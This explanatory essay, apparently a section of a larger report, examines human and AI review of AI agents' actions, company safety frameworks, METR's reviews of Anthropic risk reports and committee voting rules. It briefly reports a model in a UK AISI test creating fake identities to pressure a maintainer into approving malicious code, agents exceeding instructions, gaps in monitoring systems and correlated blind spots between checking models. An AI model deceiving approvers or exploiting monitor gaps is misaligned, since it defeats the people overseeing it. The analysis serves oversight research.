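When a coding agent asks to delete a file or install a program, the agent is the proposer and the user is the approver. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests.

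This doesn't prove that users were approving requests without checking them. If 2% of the requests were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 98%. To tell, we would need the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic didn't publish. Still, a user who approves 13 of every 14 requests may stop looking, like an inspector who rarely finds a target.

Many users also stop approving each action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to watch the work and step in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if its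 mistakes can be corrected, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

An agent may also put pressure on the approver. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to push the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm. An approver who counts each supportive comment as an independent opinion is vulnerable to this tactic.

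### When one model checks another

A company can replace the human approver with a second model. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode of Claude Code in which a separate model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. This model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

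Hiding the explanations reduces priming, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

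Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and a person reviews every question on which they disagree. If their errors are unrelated and their wrong answers random, they give the same wrong answer to about 1.3% of questions, and the person doesn't review those. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the person misses errors on 7.2% of questions, more than five times as many.

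Some of the agreement may be harmless, because every good model will appear to make the same mistake when the official answer to a question is wrong. Multiple-choice questions are also quite different from deciding whether a command is dangerous. But the result fits the experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which programs written by different coding agents often failed on the same inputs.

Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. A company that uses one model to review another should therefore measure which errors both miss, rather than rely on the models coming from different companies.

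AI models already help review company decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models.

Companies also use automated systems to monitor their internal agents, and these systems can have gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring system. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

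### Who proposes, reviews and decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release.

| Framework | Prepares the case | Reviews it | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Other staff, and usually some outside experts | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | The chief executive or a delegate |
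| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who write a safety case | An internal governance body | The same body |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind's framework requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this requirement also applies to large-scale internal use.

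Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most detailed about procedure. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft with this feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

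The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has several roles that a finance department would probably separate. The officer can propose changes to the policy, approves deployments under it, decides how to interpret it, and receives reports of possible breaches. Anthropic has limited this conflict of interest in some ways. Staff can report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, a complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and the board must approve changes to the policy.

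Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess the conclusions. The company's judgement about the threshold therefore helps determine whether anyone outside has to check that judgement. The trust can request a review in other cases. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

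Under this procedure, the outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. The review can correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it comes too late to be a four-eyes control. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust do theirs.

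Outsiders may have to wait longer for an analysis of a model used only inside the company. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can already be in use during that time.

A critical review also doesn't automatically stop anything. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has instead promised to explain why the benefits justify the risks. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

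None of the three frameworks requires the company to publish internal dissent. OpenAI's framework calls for a record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. At Anthropic, the internal feedback goes to the board and the trust along with the report, and at least 200 employees see an unredacted version. Anthropic published an internal review of its first risk report in 2025, but the current policy doesn't require it to do so again. Outside reviewers, by contrast, must say publicly where they disagree.

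### What METR found in the August report

The best-documented outside review concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's threshold is met if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than two was plausible.

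METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

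This correction depended on access to the private report, because a reader of the public one could not have known that the private one was more doubtful. The problem was that comparing an uncertain estimate with a precise cut-off had produced a reassuring sentence. The arithmetic was correct, since 1.97 is less than 2.

METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for 11 weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. The company could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models for its own tests.

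Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

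The estimates vary so widely that two careful reviewers could easily have disagreed about whether a threshold of exactly two had been crossed. The comparison periods also differ, since Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research, whereas METR used a recent 19-month period.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of missing evidence, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

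Bot Mutiny lists some other limits on the review. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from the company but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator that depends on companies for access can have a reason to be lenient even if they don't pay it.

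METR's review was not an independent double-check, because METR knew Anthropic's estimate and used the company's data. But METR did its own analysis and published conclusions that Anthropic had avoided in its public report.

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the announcement was about the company's research as a whole, not a single model.

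The timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because by then the company had three more months of its own data and had already told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

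### Earlier reviews and changes in access

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR also mostly accepted the conclusion and criticised the argument. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted text and agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly but should add analysis in places. Anthropic revised the risk report during the review, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions.

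The next review, in May, was more critical. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the supporting evidence inadequate. It doubted the company's use of a staff survey, because such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. Six months later, the same issue was the main subject of METR's dispute with the August report.

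METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic about the overall risk could mean that Anthropic was right each time, or that METR was too easily persuaded after reading the company's case first. No catastrophe has tested the conclusions. METR's specific objections at least show that it didn't accept the company's case uncritically.

The terms of access have also changed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the August report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators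 and that the company can no longer veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

### A test that went ahead without the joint board

A review procedure can also fail because nobody sends the decision to the reviewers. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

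The case became public in June 2024, when *The New York Times* reported the allegations of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

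OpenAI's own directors also learned of the missing approval by accident. In a 2025 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Keach Hagey reported that an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that, on a separate occasion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one.

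We can't tell from this case how well the joint board examined the models it did see. People didn't do what the rule described, so the first condition failed, as it did with the nurses who skipped a check. Microsoft could start the test without the board's approval, whereas a payment system would have held the transaction until someone released it. Approval after the test had started could still have limited later use, but it couldn't protect the people who had already taken part.

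### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a four-eyes control for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a security camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

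The law requires separate checks but doesn't say that the second person must be unaware of the first one's answer, so a double-check by someone who knows that answer may comply. The Act's introductory text says that one of the two can be the person operating the system, and that it may be enough for the system to record both checks automatically in its log. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they checked it.

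Two people who work independently may still both be fooled if the search returns a close lookalike, as in the Mayfield fingerprint case. Other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, would probably help more than a third look at the two faces.

The two-person requirement also has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. These are among the uses in which a false match could do the most harm, because it could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

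The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed it until 2 December 2027.

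## What the evidence implies for committees that extend AI autonomy

Nobody has measured how often committees wrongly let an AI system act with less supervision. Most of the evidence on second checks comes from nurses, lenders, payment staff and laboratory volunteers. A committee is better placed than a hospital ward on some of the five conditions and worse on others, so how far the evidence applies to a committee depends on which condition it concerns.

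A wrong autonomy decision also has wider consequences than a nurse missing a wrong dose, which endangers one patient. The decision affects everything the system does until somebody notices and reverses it.

### Where a committee is better or worse placed

Nurses in Sydney independently checked only 1% of the doses for which their hospital required it. A committee will probably follow its own procedure far more often, because it may handle only a dozen cases a year and its members don't have to leave a patient to take part. But some cases may never reach the committee, as happened with the early GPT-4 test in India, and members may barely read the ones that do. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, cites a 1996 finding that some institutional review boards, the committees that approve experiments on people, spent only one or two minutes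 on each review.

Committee members are probably less independent of one another than the experienced nurses in the 2026 simulation trial, who missed largely different errors. The members all read the same dossier and then hear one another's opinions. For example, members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committees, who are mostly outside experts, voted aloud one after another until 2007. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of votes were cast against the voter's own assessment for this reason.

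Differences in expertise partly make up for this, since a security engineer and a biologist will notice different things. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou found that FDA committees with a more varied mix of professions discussed a wider range of issues.

People who monitored a simulated plant with a partner checked about a quarter less when only the joint result counted. Committee members may loaf less than these participants did, because their decisions matter to them and each may be the only expert on some part of the case. But if all five are supposed to read the same 200 pages, each can assume that another member has read the appendix.

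Committee members also seldom find out what they missed, and finding out may not reduce their overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct this.

Adding AI reviewers would not necessarily help. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) analyses 22,500 interactions in which language models worked on problems in simulated groups. Some models, especially GPT-5.4, reasoned worse when they expected other agents to agree on an answer, but one model was unaffected. A committee that uses several AI reviewers should therefore prevent each from seeing the others' conclusions.

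A committee is least likely to meet the fourth condition, that the second person has the information, interest and power to object. Berg's risk managers more than halved defaults by reviewing files they could verify. The Swiss credit officers reviewed judgements that they couldn't verify, and corrected little of the inflation in them. An AI company's dossier is closer to the Swiss case, because the company's own staff choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Executives who decide on a release also stand to gain from it, unlike Berg's risk managers.

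If the committee only advises, its objection may not stop the decision. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied FDA decisions from 2010 to 2021. The agency followed its advisers in most cases, but when the two disagreed, the agency favoured approval more often than the advisers did. It usually did not reconvene the advisers before approving a drug they had voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA uses the committees partly to give its decisions public legitimacy.

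The last condition covers collusion and shared misunderstandings. Bribery is unlikely on an AI committee, but a shared false belief, like the one that led three people to approve the Revlon payment, is a serious problem. Members who work for the same company have probably read the same research and adopted the same ideas about how an AI system could do harm.

Research on human oversight has mostly overlooked the risk that reviewers will all make the same mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) aims to derive conditions for effective oversight, partly from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists four such conditions from earlier research: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. A committee whose members all meet these conditions could still approve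 a dangerous system if they share the same error.

### What outside reviewers found in a safety case

A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how a shared assumption can get into a dossier. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Six outsiders examined it for about one day a week over three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

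One step in the argument was that an AI system could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans. The reviewers found two counterexamples in which a single change got past ordinary controls even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

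The reviewers also noticed that the document did not define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A committee that knows what a complete dossier should contain can spot such omissions without secret information.

The review does not show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers deliberately tried to prove it was unsafe to deploy. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used the document to make one. They also had very little contact with the company, which might have been able to answer some of their questions.

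The review took about four person-months. The Colombian loan committees usually spent less than five minutes on an application. An AI committee could spend far longer on each case, but only if the company is willing to wait.

### Why a committee can't learn from its results

A committee that extends AI autonomy makes too few decisions to find out quickly whether a new approval procedure reduces failures. A bank that makes thousands of loans can find out within two years whether a new approval rule reduces defaults. If one committee procedure led to a visible failure after 10% of approvals and another after 5%, researchers would need about 430 approvals under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 approvals a year, that would take 36 years for each procedure.

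The failures may also stay hidden, or appear only after the company has replaced the system. A committee that has approved 20 systems without an accident could be careful or just lucky. If each approval had a 5% chance of causing an accident, there would still be a 36% chance of no accidents in 20 approvals.

### An example with five members

Suppose every unsafe proposal has one serious flaw. In 80% of these proposals, a reader could find the flaw in the dossier. In the other 20%, the dossier contains no sign of it. The committee has five members, each of whom independently misses 40% of the visible flaws.

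If one objection is enough to block approval, a visible flaw passes only when all five members miss it. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The committee therefore approves about 1% of the 80% of unsafe proposals with visible flaws and all of the 20% with hidden flaws, or about 21% in total.

If it takes three objections to block approval, a visible flaw passes when two or fewer members notice it. The chance is 1.0% that nobody notices it, 7.7% that exactly one member does, and 23.0% that exactly two do, for a total of 31.7%. Since 80% of flaws are visible, 25.4% of all flaws pass this way, and the hidden flaws bring the total to about 45%.

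A single reviewer would approve 52% of the unsafe proposals, and a committee of five that decides by majority would do only slightly better. Under the one-objection rule, expanding the committee from five members to nine lowers the share of unsafe proposals approved from 20.8% to 20.02%. Adding more members can't lower it below 20%, because they can only find flaws that the dossier reveals.

The one-objection rule also blocks many safe proposals. In the table, each member is assumed to wrongly object to 10% of safe proposals. The table also includes a case in which half the visible flaws are easy to spot and half are hard. Each member then misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which is still 40% on average.

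| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved if half the visible flaws are hard | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 21% | 27% | 41% |
| Four of five | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| Three of five | 45% | 54% | 1% |

When some flaws are hard for everyone to notice, a majority vote approves unsafe proposals slightly more often than a single reviewer would. Most members notice the easy flaws anyway, but the one or two who notice a hard flaw are outvoted.

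The best way to improve the committee depends on its voting rule. Suppose access to test data reduces the share of hidden flaws from 20% to 10%. The share of unsafe proposals that pass then falls from 21% to 11% if one objection blocks approval, but only from 45% to 39% under majority voting. If members instead read more carefully and miss only 20% of visible flaws, the share that pass barely changes under the one-objection rule but falls from 45% to 25% under majority voting.

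The one-objection rule also works only if the person who objects holds out. In Schikora's bribery game, officials who objected at first often gave in.

### Six measures and the evidence for them

No measure has strong support, because nobody has tested one on committees that make autonomy decisions. In this table, "moderate" means a field experiment, or several studies that agree, supports the measure in another setting, and "weak" means the support is mostly indirect.

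| Measure | What it is meant to improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgements before discussion | Independence | Moderate |
| Access to original data | Information | Moderate |
| A reviewer not rewarded for release | Willingness to object | Moderate |
| Planted flaws | Effort, and knowledge of the detection rate | Weak |
| Named responsibility | Effort | Weak |
| Fewer but deeper reviews | Thoroughness | Weak |

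The closest evidence on written judgements before discussion comes from the FDA, whose committees began voting simultaneously in August 2007, with members explaining their votes only afterwards. Chan and Markou studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. They attribute about half of the fall to broader discussions. According to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan thinks people prepare less and ask fewer questions when they expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote.

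The recommendations may also have improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, companies or the agency later withdrew 6 of 70 (8.6%) from before the change and 5 of 145 (3.4%) from after it, though the difference could be due to chance. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, the share that later needed one fell from 33% to 9%. The committees didn't become clearly stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it.

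But every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. After adjustment, the estimated rate of new boxed warnings was 94% lower. That drop seems too large for a voting rule alone to have caused, so other changes probably contributed.

The FDA members also discussed each case before they voted, so the study is more direct evidence for hiding votes than for writing judgements down before the discussion. One reason to do both is that discussion can still influence hidden votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA's panel for circulatory devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously.

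Written notes can also preserve doubts that a group would otherwise forget. The outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's safety case each wrote down their concerns before working together. When they reread these notes at the end, they found several important points the group had never developed. One was that a system might be partly capable of scheming, whereas the safety case treated the ability as all or nothing.

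**Access to original data** is the only one of the six measures that directly reduces the share of hidden flaws. GAO investigators showed why it matters when they invented a medical device and asked three review boards to approve a trial of it. They falsely told one board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have found no record of the clearance, but the board did not check and voted unanimously to approve the trial.

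Journal editors have a similar problem with fabricated research. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined trials submitted to a medical journal. Editors often can't identify problematic trials without the data on individual patients, because a summary table can look normal.

A committee can check a dossier for omissions by reading a random sample of the AI system's test records instead of all of them. If 2% of the records show a problem that the dossier leaves out, a member who reads 100 has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. The committee has to choose the sample itself, since the proposer could otherwise supply 100 records without the problem. Even then, the member has to recognise the problem, and the records can't show behaviour that the tests never triggered.

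The best evidence for using a reviewer who is not rewarded for release is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), about half of 473 plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

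Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, and the plants also polluted less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. But the researchers introduced all the changes together and can't say how much each one helped. An AI company that only paid its reviewers a fixed fee should expect a smaller effect.

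Financial ties don't always make people lenient. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that FDA advisers with ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval when conflicts were defined narrowly, as the agency defines them, but less likely when they were defined more broadly. People with ties are often the leading experts, so excluding all of them could deprive a committee of some of its best critics.

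Several proposals apply this idea to AI. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an internal team report on each model a company wants to use internally, and that an independent board make the final decision. The board would have less reason to approve, but if it relied on the team's report, it would still miss whatever the report left out.

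A trusted person could insert a serious flaw into a dossier and reveal it before any approval takes effect. The GAO tested boards this way with an invented device. One board approved it unanimously, while two others raised so many questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one of those two called the proposal "junk". Three boards are too few to estimate a detection rate, especially since the GAO picked boards that asked for less paperwork. But US rules require such boards to have at least five members, so the unanimous approval shows that a whole group can miss a flaw that others find obvious.

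*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. Planting flaws in the dossiers a committee reviews is one such experiment. If a committee receives 12 planted flaws in a year and finds 70% of them, its measured detection rate has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. The committee could get more practice from old dossiers whose flaws came to light later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong.

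Whether planted flaws keep people alert is less clear. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after the AI agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly in between. If alertness fades that quickly, a test with planted flaws won't help with a decision made two months later.

Putting committee members' names on a document probably motivates them less than the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments. A company could assign each part of the dossier to one member and require them to record which evidence they examined.

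*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) analyzes responsibility formally. In one of its examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. When both do, each is responsible, because each could have prevented the deaths. By this reasoning, if any of the five members can block approval, all five are responsible for every bad approval. This rule catches the most flaws but also spreads responsibility most widely, which is a reason to combine it with individual assignments. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test how people behave.

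A committee with 240 hours a year could spend four hours on each of 60 cases or 20 hours on each of 12. The second option seems better if the other 48 cases are easy to reverse. ISMP similarly advises hospitals to do fewer but more thorough double-checks, but no study has compared the two approaches for committees. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but the extra time may not have caused the discovery, because investigating a defect also takes time.

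Depth of review matters because a safety case can fail at any step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined part of an argument about cyberattacks that had seven components. If the components are independent and all have to hold, a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%. A committee that reads quickly and finds every step plausible could easily overlook how these small doubts accumulate.

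### Objections

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a committee, or a user of a coding agent, is rubber-stamping, since most proposals may be safe. Staff may also drop weak proposals because they expect hard questions, as loan officers may have done at Berg's bank. The FDA's advisers recommended only about 70% of drugs, but the agency asks them about its most difficult cases. A better sign of real review is how often the committee changes a proposal, for example by adding a limit on what the system may do. The Colombian loan committees rarely refused an application but often changed the amount.

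Stricter review also refuses more safe proposals. In the example with five members, suppose that 10% of proposals are unsafe. Requiring four votes instead of three is then worthwhile if approving an unsafe proposal does more than about four times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Requiring all five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if it does more than about 48 times as much harm. A committee probably doesn't need unanimity to let a coding agent edit files that have reliable backups, but it might for a system that could copy itself outside the company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends a simple majority for reversible, lower-risk decisions and a larger one for decisions that may be irreversible.

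Committees can become too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* argues that a single vote rarely decides the outcome in a large group, so members who care about personally voting the right way may put that ahead of helping the group decide well. An AI committee could reject fewer safe proposals by treating an objection as a reason to investigate instead of a final refusal, much as English breast screening centres use arbitration. Suppose that one objection is enough to start an investigation, which confirms 90% of the real flaws members raise and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. The committee would then approve 29% of unsafe proposals and refuse 8% of safe ones. That is hardly better than requiring four votes if the members' misses are unrelated. But if half the visible flaws are hard to spot, it would approve 34% of unsafe proposals, compared with 41% under the four-vote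 rule.

Investigations take time, and delay matters to a company whose competitors are about to release a similar system. A limited trial could lessen this problem. For example, the committee could let an agent act alone on one reversible type of task while a person still approves everything else. But a trial reveals only the problems that occur in that setting, and a system might behave differently once it has more access.

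The most serious objection is that evidence about routine tasks may not apply to rare decisions. This is probably true of findings about the effects of repetition. People who repeat a check can start doing it by habit or stop expecting to find errors, and neither is likely to happen in the same way to a committee that meets once a month.

Other findings don't depend on repetition. A shared misunderstanding, as in the Revlon case, or a lack of information, as at the Swiss banks, could affect a committee's first decision. Both may be worse when the subject is new and nobody has seen the usual mistakes.

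The FDA committees are the closest comparison, since their experts spend most of a day on one difficult case. But they meet in public and their members don't work for the agency. Chan and Markou suggest that disagreement may have worse consequences for members of permanent committees, who have to go on working together. If so, hiding votes until everyone has decided could help an AI company's committee even more than it helped the FDA's, though Chan and Markou did not test this.
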